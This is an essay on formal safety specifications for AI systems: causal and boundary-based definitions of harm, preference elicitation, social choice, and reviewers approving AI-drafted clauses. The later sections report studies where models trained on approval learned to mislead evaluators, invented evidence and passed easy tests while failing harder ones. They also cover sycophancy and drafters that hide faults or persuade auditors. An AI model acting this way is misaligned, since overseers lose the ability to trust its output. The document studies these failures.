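The philosopher Ben Bradley proposed in 2012 to give up the concept of harm because every account of it faced serious counterexamples. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that many of the difficulties come from an unclear idea of causation. Their definition uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that determine how each depends on the others. One variable stands for the outcome, and each outcome has a utility u between 0 and 1. The model also has a *default utility* d, the level someone could normally expect in that situation.

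An action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if

1. u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default, and
2. taking x instead of some alternative x′ caused o instead of a better outcome o′.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the outcome that would really have followed from x′ is no worse than o.

The definition tests for causation by changing the action while allowing some other facts to stay as they actually were. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels in a nearby camp were about to kill all the refugees. Under ARIA's formula, the bombing would cause no new harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. Under the causal definition, one can remove the bombing and hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees then survive, so the drone harmed them.

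Their hardest case is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, has 10 seconds to respond to an alert. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and let the default be 1.

Bob's 0.5 is below the default. If we remove the turn into the fence but hold fixed that he did not hit the stationary car, he is unhurt. The turn therefore harmed him. But without the turn he would actually have hit the stationary car, which is worse, so the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can say that its car harmed Bob and was right to do so.

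Bob disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without a scratch. If the model includes the alert as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute. They want the definition to show that it is about which options the model should include. But settling it would also require predicting how Bob would have driven, so the definition of harm can depend on a predictor of behaviour.

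The default utility also depends on people. Under the definition, a customer who doesn't tip a waiter harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in European countries where they don't. The causal model is the same in both places. People who disagree about euthanasia may agree on all the facts but choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage and give no general method for choosing the default. For a guaranteed-safe system, someone therefore has to write social expectations into the specification or have a machine learn them.

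*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action instead of a default utility, much as ARIA's formula uses doing nothing as its baseline. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never cause harm. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them counts as doing no harm even when the medicine sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Richens and colleagues answer that using a default utility makes some harmless actions count as harmful. In their example of a drowning soldier, an action causes an outcome below the default utility, but they think calling the action harmful is intuitively wrong.

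Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, call the causal definition an appealing starting point, but say it would be very hard to cover everyone's utilities and all the later effects of an event in a complex world model. In the worst case, checking for harm also becomes impractical in large models. Beckers and colleagues think this will rarely matter, because they expect the models to have few variables or to describe many people with the same small model. That may not hold for a grid with thousands of machines and millions of customers. Beckers and colleagues also argue that it is not always appropriate to add up each person's probable harm, which would make the formula account for how many people are harmed.

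### Boundaries

Dalrymple's favoured candidate for Q does not use the word "harm". It builds on work by Garrabrant and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who were trying to formalise the *boundary* between a living thing and its surroundings. The AI would have to avoid crossing people's boundaries or letting others cross them.

The mathematical tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once the state of the blanket is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside, or

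I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

For a person, the blanket is roughly the skin, the senses and the muscles. When a bullet passes through the skin, the state of the organs depends directly on the bullet's path, and the equation no longer holds. A specification could score a violation by how far the quantity rises above 0.

Defining harm as the violation of a person's boundary, or Markov blanket, requires much less ethics than listing human values. Dalrymple hoped that a verifier could check for violations even when the world model describes things in unfamiliar terms, because a blanket depends on patterns of influence and not on human concepts such as injury. He described a "night watchman" AI that would protect everyone's boundaries and do little else. Its score would be the lowest score of any citizen, where 0 means that nobody has violated the citizen's boundary and the citizen has a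 basic share of natural resources. If two citizens score 0 and a third scores −5, the AI scores −5, and nothing it does for the other two can raise that. Dalrymple accepted that the watchman would have to be able to threaten force, and that a failure in it could be disastrous.

By his own examples, the protection would cover deaths from violence and pandemics, because bullets and viruses come from outside the boundary, but not cancer, which grows inside it. An AI that entered the body to remove a tumour would itself be crossing the boundary.

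A specification based on boundaries still needs a predictor of behaviour and some way to tell a vaccine from a virus. Asbestos fibres cross the body's boundary before they cause cancer, but air, food and medicine cross it too. People need most of these crossings, so the specification has to list the permitted ones or set limits, such as 80 decibels for noise. Preventing a pandemic also requires predicting whom people will meet, and a vaccine itself crosses the boundary to stop a virus from crossing it.

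### Consent, persuasion and economic harm

The critic argued that crossing a boundary can be the right thing to do, as when a surgeon cuts through a patient's skin. A proponent replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added that consent does not always cancel a violation. The reply works for a patient who understands the operation and signs a form. If the patient is unconscious, the AI would have to predict whether she would agree, so it would again need a predictor of approval. If the specification accepts any signature as consent, an AI could obtain signatures by pressure or by leaving out the risks, but checking that consent is informed means modelling what the patient understands.

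Persuasion is a harder case because words reach a person through the senses, where the blanket allows influence to pass. An AI could therefore talk someone into handing over their savings without violating the equation. Some proponents also count violations of a person's autonomy as harm, which would cover manipulation, but then the specification has to distinguish manipulation from honest argument. That is close to the distinction that Garrabrant saw no hope of drawing in 2021. Dalrymple's 2023 plan dealt with much of this danger by keeping a superhuman AI in a box. People would take out only plans for limited tasks over a limited time, after checking that the plans respected human boundaries. These plans could still include messages that other systems would send to the public.

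In the critic's economic example, an AI runs the whole economy until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone might starve, although the AI has not touched anybody. The proponent tentatively suggested that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and so a violation. This protects people only if there was a promise, and the specification would have to represent agreements and what people gave up by relying on them. Dalrymple's night watchman would partly cover the case through the minimum share of natural resources, but people who have forgotten how to farm could do little with a share of farmland.

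Smaller economic harms raise the opposite problem. An AI that helps one shop win customers from another crosses no boundary, and most people would want to allow it even though the losing shopkeeper is worse off. If "Harmed" in ARIA's formula included lost income, almost any useful commercial system would fail, because it would nearly always cause somebody to lose money.

The critic also argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. The proponent wondered whether the rule should minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare. A rule that minimised violations would allow both the insulin pump that reduces harm from 10 cases to 8 and a grid controller that injured 5 people in one town to save 7 in another.

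## Turning people's preferences into a specification

A rule that depends on consent, or on how much disruption people will accept, requires somebody to ask them. *Elicitation* is the process of getting people to state their preferences and risk limits precisely enough for engineers to formalise. A resident might say, "I don't mind a short power cut, as long as it isn't on a cold night." Before a grid controller can apply her preference, somebody has to question her, interpret the answer, write it as a formal clause, combine it with her neighbours' preferences, and correct it later if it is wrong. The solver receives only the finished clause, so other people and programs have to model her.

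In October 2024 Dalrymple's programme offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months on how the public could shape its specifications and how society could govern the resulting systems. It funded six teams. Markus Brill's team applies social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to safety preferences. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, work on better formal models of society. Aviv Ovadya's team works on public deliberation about AI specifications. The other three projects cover AI that follows the law, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and verification that protects privacy.

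### Questions, choices and behaviour

The simplest method is to ask the resident how long a power cut she would tolerate. Her answer depends on the wording, so whoever writes the question has to predict how she will read it. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared survey statements written by a language model with versions that a model had also pretested and revised. Members of the public, recruited online, liked the revised versions for being more specific. Experts generally preferred the shorter originals, and one thought the revised versions demanded too high a reading age. The human model here is the survey designer's or the language model's prediction of what respondents will understand, and the two groups disagreed about it.

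A second method is to offer the resident pairs of plans, such as one long cut in the evening or two short ones in the morning, and record which she picks, so she doesn't have to put a number on anything. But *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that choosing between pairs very probably won't give the same result as ranking a full list, though it should for a fully rational person. People tend to favour the first and last items on a list, for example. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the preferences of AI models, handles order effects by changing the order of the options and recording how often each is chosen. Suppose the resident picks the evening cut 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, and an analyst has to decide whether that is a mild preference or no preference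 at all.

The last method is to watch what a person does and infer what she wants, as the robot does in an assistance game. Nobody has to ask her questions, but engineers have to supply a formula that connects her preferences to her actions.

### Different preferences, same behaviour

Suppose a grid company pays households to let it pause their heating for an hour. Let p be the payment in pounds, h the harm that an hour without heating does to the household, and m the value of a pound to it. The noisily rational model that Fisac and colleagues used for pedestrians would give the probability of accepting as

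1 / (1 + e^(−β(mp − h))),

where β measures how consistently the household follows its own preferences.

If a household accepts an offer of £2 about 73% of the time, then β(2m − h) is 1. When m is 1, this fits a household with h = 1 and β = 1, but also one with h = 1.9 and β = 10. An offer of £1.50 would distinguish them, because the model predicts that the first household will accept it 62% of the time and the second 2%.

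Some differences between households stay hidden however many offers the company makes. Since β(mp − h) equals βm(p − h/m), behaviour depends only on βm and h/m. A comfortable household with β, m and h all equal to 1 accepts as often, at every price, as a poor household with β = 0.2, m = 5 and h = 5. The cold does the poor household five times as much harm, but that household also needs the money five times as much. If engineers read a low price as a sign of little harm, the specification will let the controller treat the two homes alike. The data also fit a household that enjoys the cold, dislikes money and usually picks the option it likes less, with β, m and h all equal to −1.

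This is the *identifiability problem*, in which different preferences can fit the same behaviour and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Kalman's inverse question had a similar limit, since we can work out the ratio of a controller's two weights from its gain, but not the engineer's reasons for choosing it. Engineers can get a unique answer only by adding an assumption. If they assume that every household is equally consistent, they will wrongly conclude that the poor household and the comfortable one are the same.

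Edelman and Lowe see this as a fault in the whole practice of representing values as preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on designing AI and institutions together, they and about 28 co-authors from philosophy, economics and AI argue that a record of choices doesn't show why people made them. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

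### Interviews by language models

A language model can ask people the reasons for their preferences, and it can talk to thousands of them at once. In one of the largest such studies, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 people a two-hour interview led by AI and used it to predict their answers to a standard social survey. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether hour-long interviews by a language model could predict 46 people's personality measures and their decisions in 25 dilemmas involving values. The interviews conveyed people's traits but not the policies by which they decide.

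The sample is small, but the distinction matters for a specification. An interviewer might learn that the resident is cautious and public-spirited without learning whether she would accept a cut on a cold night to keep a hospital running, which is the information needed to write a clause. A language model that has learned only her traits will rely on its general knowledge of cautious, public-spirited people, so the clause will describe them instead of her.

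Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) tested a system called DITTO, which builds questions into the interfaces that AI generates for its users. DITTO normally chooses for itself which of its twelve elicitation techniques to present. Twelve participants each spent about two hours with it, including three 25-minute tasks, and one aim was to see how it brings out preferences that "might otherwise remain unformed or unexpressed". A study this small can describe reactions but not how common they are. Preferences formed this way also make a specification harder to check. If the resident had no view on power cuts until a program led her to one, there is no earlier view to compare with the result.

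### From a sentence to a clause

If the resident's sentence is unchanged after the interview, a drafter, human or AI, might write: *the probability that any home loses power for more than 60 minutes at a stretch, while the outdoor temperature is below 5°C, must be under 1% each winter.* The drafter has decided that "short" means an hour, that "cold" refers to the air outside, and that a 1% chance each winter is low enough. The clause represents her preferences, and the drafter chose its numbers using a model of what she probably meant.

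The clause has a loophole. A controller could cut her power for 59 minutes, restore it for one, and repeat this all night. She would be without power 98% of the time, and the certificate would still be valid. She didn't mention repeated cuts because no person would have thought she was allowing them.

One could avoid the translation by leaving her sentence in ordinary language and having an AI interpret it. Edelman and colleagues argue that this makes the system less reliable. If an AI model's only instruction is to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could reasonably provide the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so each new case requires a fresh interpretation, and nobody can prove anything about the outcome. In 2022 davidad similarly argued for formal specifications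 because people's informal judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person when the same situation comes up in a different form. He compared a formal limit on bad outcomes to laws, which define more and more precisely what a society will not allow.

Edelman's team wants a *thick model of value*, something between a bare preference and free text. Such a model constrains what can count as a value and records how values support one another. If the resident worries about cold nights because of her baby's health, the clause should refer to the temperature in the baby's room and need not apply when the family is away. A drafter who knows the reason can extend the clause to cases that nobody discussed, including the 59-minute cuts.

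Edelman and colleagues' main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, and records that as the value, whereas a plain survey might collect slogans from both sides. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Thick models also require more human modelling than a survey does, because the interviewer has to distinguish a value from a slogan or a passing taste.

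### Combining preferences

People want different things, and a specification for the whole grid has to combine their preferences. Majority voting can fail at this. Suppose a third of residents rank three plans in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever plan is chosen, a majority would prefer another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that simple ways of combining preferences can produce cycles like this or contradictory conclusions.

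The bargaining solver in davidad's 2022 plan picks a policy that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, which economists call *Pareto-optimal*. Usually several policies qualify. A standard way to choose among them, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is to pick the one with the highest product of gains, measured from what each party would have without an agreement. The product is low if either party gains very little.

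Suppose two towns, North and South, have to choose between policies A, B and C. North's gains are 6, 4 and 2 respectively, and South's are 1, 3 and 4. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, and B has the highest Nash product. If the language model that summarised South's interviews mistook polite interest in C for enthusiasm and recorded a gain of 7 instead of 4, C would have the highest Nash product.

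| Policy | North's gain | South's gain | Nash product | Product with South's gain from C misread as 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Policy C wins. The solver has made no mistake, and the checker would accept a certificate that C has the highest product. North gets 2 instead of 4 because of one wrong number, and any figure above 6 in its place would have had the same effect.

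The method is more robust against other errors. If the model had exaggerated all of South's gains by the same factor, every product would have risen by that factor and B would still have won. But allowing lotteries, as davidad's plan does, makes the damage from the single misreading worse. B beats every lottery between the policies when the figures are correct, but the misread figure makes the best choice appear to be a lottery that picks A a third of the time and C the rest. South's true average gain from that lottery is 3, the same as from B, while North's falls from 4 to about 3.3. The solver has then chosen an option that is worse than B for North and no better for South, which it was built to avoid.

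### Consent and minorities

A guaranteed-safe specification often needs a list of acceptable options more than a single winner, since the solver will choose among whatever the specification permits. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a product of Brill's ARIA project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to draw up such a list. They mention energy grids, whose operators decide which actions an automated system may take without human approval. In their setup, each person rates every option and says which ones she finds acceptable. A rule then returns the set that society accepts, which may contain every option or none.

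Suppose there are 100 residents and ten plans for sharing out power cuts. Under one plan, the same estate loses power every evening. The 75 residents who live elsewhere find it acceptable and the 25 on the estate do not, so a majority rule admits it. Dong and colleagues' *disapproval veto core* lets minorities block plans in proportion to their size. A quarter of the population can block a plan if they all reject it and all prefer more than three quarters of the plans to it. With ten plans, the estate can therefore block the two it likes least.

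This protects minorities but can admit plans that hardly anyone supports, if the opponents agree on nothing else. The researchers prefer the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the plan. On the estate, 25 objecting residents count as a third when 75 accept the plan, so they can block their three worst plans. A plan that fewer than half of people accept can never pass.

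They tested the rules on five datasets. In one, annotators ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. For 50 of the prompts, majority approval admitted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of power. For 52, the simple veto core admitted an answer that most people rejected. In 60 cases built from a survey of 301 people about who should receive a kidney, majority approval had the first fault in 37 and the simple veto core had the second in all 60. The approval-weighted version had neither fault in any dataset.

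These results concern the rules, not the accuracy of the input. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, but a resident who wants more power to block plans could call tolerable ones unacceptable. In the kidney data, people weighted eight features of a patient, and the researchers calculated which of 100 hypothetical patients each person would accept. Another dataset used moral weights learned from 137 people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. A rule that combines such data counts the votes of models of people, so it inherits any errors in the models.

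Formalising the result may also be difficult. When the options form a continuous range, such as every possible schedule of power cuts, the set that a veto rule accepts can have an irregular shape. It is an open question whether anyone can describe such sets concisely enough to put them in a specification.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The clause about cold nights contained a limit of 1%, but the resident never mentioned a probability. Such limits are hard to elicit because few people have a view on whether 1% or 0.5% is right. Dalrymple's programme suggested *societal risk curves*, which regulators of nuclear power and aviation use. Such a curve shows how often people will tolerate accidents that kill at least N people. If the tolerable frequency is 0.001/N a year, an accident that kills at least one person may happen once in 1,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 may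 happen once in 100,000 years. If it is 0.001/N², an accident that kills at least 100 may happen only once in 10 million years. ARIA's formula for new harms did not account for how many people an accident hurts, and a curve would correct this. But choosing between the curves means deciding how much worse one disaster is than many small accidents, which no expert can calculate.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the specification encode society's criteria for risk, so there must be some reason to think a threshold reflects those criteria. AI companies have given little reason to think theirs do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators on acceptable risk, because it found no evidence that the developer had done so. The case is stronger for Britain's grid, where a regulator examines the figures, though customers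 take no direct part.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that most people affected by an AI system won't be experts. They recommend deliberation, or representation by bodies such as regulators and advocacy groups. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's wishes carry. This would change the outcome of the bargaining example. If North had three residents for each one in South, and the solver cubed North's gain to reflect its larger population, A would score 216, B 192 and C 32. Bachmann's team would also ask people whether they want an AI system for the job at all before asking about its limits.

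### The elicitor's human model

An AI *elicitor* saves time by asking fewer questions, so it has to predict the answers to the rest. Ranking 20 plans completely can take 62 or more yes-or-no answers, because there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Five answers from the resident can distinguish only 32 groups of orders, and the rest of the ranking comes from what the elicitor already assumes about people like her. Without those assumptions, it would have to ask every question, and most people would give up.

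Even choosing the five questions requires a theory of people. Edelman and colleagues give the example of finding out whether someone values integrity. An interviewer would have to ask about particular conflicts, such as those between honesty and kindness, and would already need to understand integrity to know which conflicts to ask about.

So a good elicitor contains a detailed human model, which the arrangement has moved from the solver's inputs to the program that talks to people. This has some value because the elicitor doesn't need to be superhuman, and people can test its predictions in a way they can't test a solver's general knowledge of them. Someone else could ask the resident to make 20 of the comparisons that the elicitor filled in, without showing her its predictions. If the elicitor had got 18 right, engineers would have some idea how far to trust the rest.

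The test shows only that the elicitor predicts her answers. If she has spent an hour talking to it, she may have picked up those answers from it, and the test would still give a high score. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell preferences a user would have reported unprompted from the model's suggestions that the user accepted. This matters even more when people review finished drafts.

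### Deliberation and revision

The programme would let people argue about the specification and change it. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann wants tools for stakeholders that work even when knowledge is tacit or spread across several parties. She also wants ways for teams to update specifications as they learn more, and bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about people's attitudes to risk. If this succeeds, specifications should come close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection".

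Revision would catch some of the errors above. After the first night of 59-minute cuts, the resident would complain, and a drafter could add a limit on the total time without power. A bargaining method could also have treated South's gain from policy C as a range from 4 to 7 and judged each policy by its lowest possible product. It would then have picked B, since C could score as little as 8.

But people have to notice an error before they can correct it. In the bargaining example, South gets 4 from C instead of the 3 it would have had from B, so it has no reason to object. North gains only 2 from C, when B would have given it 4, but it would find this out only if somebody showed it the figures for B and questioned the number recorded for South. North can't check that number, because it concerns what people in South want.

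Deliberation has a further difficulty because it is supposed to change people's minds. After a discussion, the resident may accept longer cuts because she has learned what they save or because she was tired of being the only one to object, and the revised clause would be the same either way. Dalrymple's programme cited research on the instability of moral preferences when listing the limitations its teams should try to overcome. If people's answers vary between sessions anyway, some revisions will only record that variation.

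Using what people would endorse on reflection as the standard also requires a human model. Nobody can observe what a country's residents would conclude after unlimited thought, so somebody has to estimate it from what the few hundred participants concluded in the hours they had.

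## When an AI drafts the specification that people approve

The division between drafting and solving is weakest where people approve clauses that a language model helped write. The model has learned from human text how people argue and what they overlook, and the people approving the clauses have limited time. The solver and the checker both treat the approved text as correct, so any mistakes in it carry over into every later proof.

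Trust therefore "concentrates into the specs", in Ammann's words, and Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains why comparing the specification with the user's written request is not enough. People leave things out of their requests, so even a specification that follows the request faithfully will usually allow programs the user would reject. The comparison won't reveal these programs, because the request doesn't rule them out either. The resident's sentence about short power cuts matched the drafter's 60-minute clause, but neither excluded a night of 59-minute cuts.

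A faulty clause can get past the approver through honest error, selection or deliberate steering, and these need different amounts of knowledge about people:

- **Honest error:** the drafter gets a clause wrong and the approver misses it. The drafter needs no human model for this.
- **Selection:** developers keep the drafts that reviewers approve, or train the drafting model on reviewers' verdicts. The model may start with no information about the reviewers, but training on their verdicts builds a predictor of approval into it.
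- **Deliberate steering:** the drafter has an aim of its own and words or defends a clause so that people accept it. This requires some prediction of what will persuade them.

### How often drafts are wrong

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They ran each specification on concrete cases, including invalid inputs and wrong answers that it should reject. Many cases came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1% and three open-source models on 21.5% to 25.5%.

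Many of the faulty specifications were too weak. In the paper's simplest example, a program has to find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list, and a faulty specification accepts any place where it occurs. For nearly a fifth of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's specification accepted everything it should have but also something it should have rejected. The model could often solve a problem that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had one correct answer per input and for which its specification was wrong. It had written a correct Python program for 153 of them.

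A drafter can also copy a mistake from the system that its specification is supposed to constrain. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program in each of 1,403 cases. The program was wrong in 903 cases, and the models were not told this. A faithful specification should make the proof fail on a wrong program. Each model produced a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts on these programs (about 7%), the wrong program passed verification. The specification had followed the program's mistake in 111 of these attempts and was too weak to expose it in the other 74.

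Wang's team had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the models could probably do better. The result still suggests that a model should not see the grid controller while drafting the controller's specification, whereas the 2026 thesis would allow the same model to write both.

Mathematicians who translate theorems into formal language face the same problem. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading system's formal translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning of the original. One of its examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. One faulty translation fails to exclude the empty set, and another is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem. Both would enter a library as valid statements, and later proofs could build on them.

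### How much reviewers miss

Experts can overlook faults of this kind. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check found this, along with three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

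In a controlled experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people, some trained in formal methods, to judge whether rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time, would keep an agent in a simple capture-the-flag game out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They also tended to say yes, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. An approver with that tendency would tend to let through invalid clauses, which are the ones that matter most to catch.

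*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) bases its conclusion partly on an experiment in which 86 participants each judged ten formal statements about what a program returns. The researchers chose ten because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. A session took 45 to 60 minutes, and at that pace one person would need 15 to 20 hours to judge 200 clauses.

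Some studies report better results, though they don't measure how many faults reviewers overlook. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, 17 graduate students rated a tool's specifications highly for accuracy, but a drafter that had learned to please reviewers would also get high ratings.

### Two hundred clauses

Suppose a model drafts a grid specification with 200 clauses, 2% of the clauses are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. The draft has 4 faults on average, and 0.8 of them survive. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

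1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

These rates may be optimistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 22% of its specifications wrong, which would be an error rate of about 2.5% per clause if each had ten clauses. If reviewers caught only 45% of faults, the overall accuracy in Siu's experiment, 2.2 faults would survive.

The solver is likely to find and use any gap that makes its task easier, so a fault left in the specification is worse than one in ordinary software, where a bug may sit for years in code that nobody runs.

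### Picking the drafts that pass

Selection can raise the number of faults left after review, even if nobody trains a model. Suppose half of the drafts are in a plain style, in which reviewers catch 80% of the faults, and half are in a dense style, in which they catch 40%. Drafts in both styles start with an average of 4 faults. If the reviewers corrected every fault they found, a plain draft would keep 0.8 faults on average and a dense one 2.4, for an overall average of 1.6.

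Suppose the reviewers want a clean draft, so they ask for a new one whenever they find a fault and approve the first in which they find none. A plain draft passes about 4% of the time and a dense one about 20%. About 83% of approved drafts are therefore dense, and an approved draft contains about 2.2 faults on average. The reviewers would do better to have the faults corrected than to ask for a new draft.

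Training on approval goes further because it changes the AI that drafts the specification. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to predict people's ratings, and train the main model to score well on those predictions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of this training on two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

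Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs people accepted rose by about 18 points.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering model learned to pick or invent supporting evidence. The students mostly checked programs with two or three easy tests, so the researchers approximated human judgement by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones, and its code became harder to read. A method that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance on these models.

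The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, but later work has treated the problem as general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses Wen's results, in which approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, as an example of how training on a flawed reward can make a model switch abruptly to a persuasive style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when people's preference data makes a model more inclined to agree with them. The problem has also occurred in a widely used product. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that it encouraged a user who felt like a god.

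### What training on approval could do to the 200 clauses

Reviewers who catch 80% of faults could be catching 95% of the obvious ones and 5% of the hidden ones, if five in every six faults are obvious. Training the drafter on their verdicts then teaches it to remove obvious faults, by correcting them or replacing them with hidden ones.

| Drafter | Faults in the draft | Faults that reviewers find | Faults that survive |
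|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Trained, corrects every obvious fault | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Trained, corrects half and hides half | 2.33 | 0.12 | 2.22 |
| Trained, hides every obvious fault | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

After any of these kinds of training, reviewers find almost nothing wrong and may conclude that the drafter has improved. But the approved text gets worse if the drafter hides more than about 1 in 19 of the obvious faults instead of correcting them. Wen's models were closer to the bottom row, since approval of their output rose and its correctness did not.

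A machine can also judge whether a specification is faithful. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that some systems for translating mathematics into formal language use a language model's judgements of faithfulness to train the translator or filter its output. When Agarwal's team asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong. Such a judge is useful as a filter because it removes about three quarters of the faulty specifications, but training on its judgements would reward the other quarter.

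### Drafters that argue for a clause

A drafting model could also defend a bad clause in conversation with the approver. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI models changed opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. The models also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

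The experts in this research did the persuading, so it does not show that AI can talk an expert into a mistake. Knowing more about the subject helped people only a little. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. However, an engineer can test a claim about a clause, whereas most policy opinions have no right answer. Hackenburg's team nevertheless mentions people who audit AI systems as people a misaligned system might try to persuade.

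The AI models' advantage seems to have come mostly from writing more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held an AI model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters given extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This kind of persuasion does not require a detailed model of the individual approver.

A drafting model may change people's views without arguing for anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards. If a drafting model keeps suggesting 60 minutes as the meaning of "short", the resident may come to agree, and a later check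 of her preferences would then seem to confirm the clause.

In both experiments, researchers told the model which side to take, so neither shows a model pursuing its own aim, and neither involved a formal specification. The evidence for deliberate steering is therefore much weaker than the evidence for honest error or selection.

### Showing people cases instead of formulas

Reviewers can judge what a clause permits without reading the clause. For the limit on power cuts, a program could show the resident the night of 59-minute cuts and ask whether she minds. The 2022 plan by davidad extended this to the world model. Some of the AI modellers would look for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising, such as a city whose demand falls to zero every midnight. Each such sequence would reveal either an error in the model or a fact the reviewers did not know.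 The auditing tools that Ammann wants would also bring up edge cases and counterexamples.

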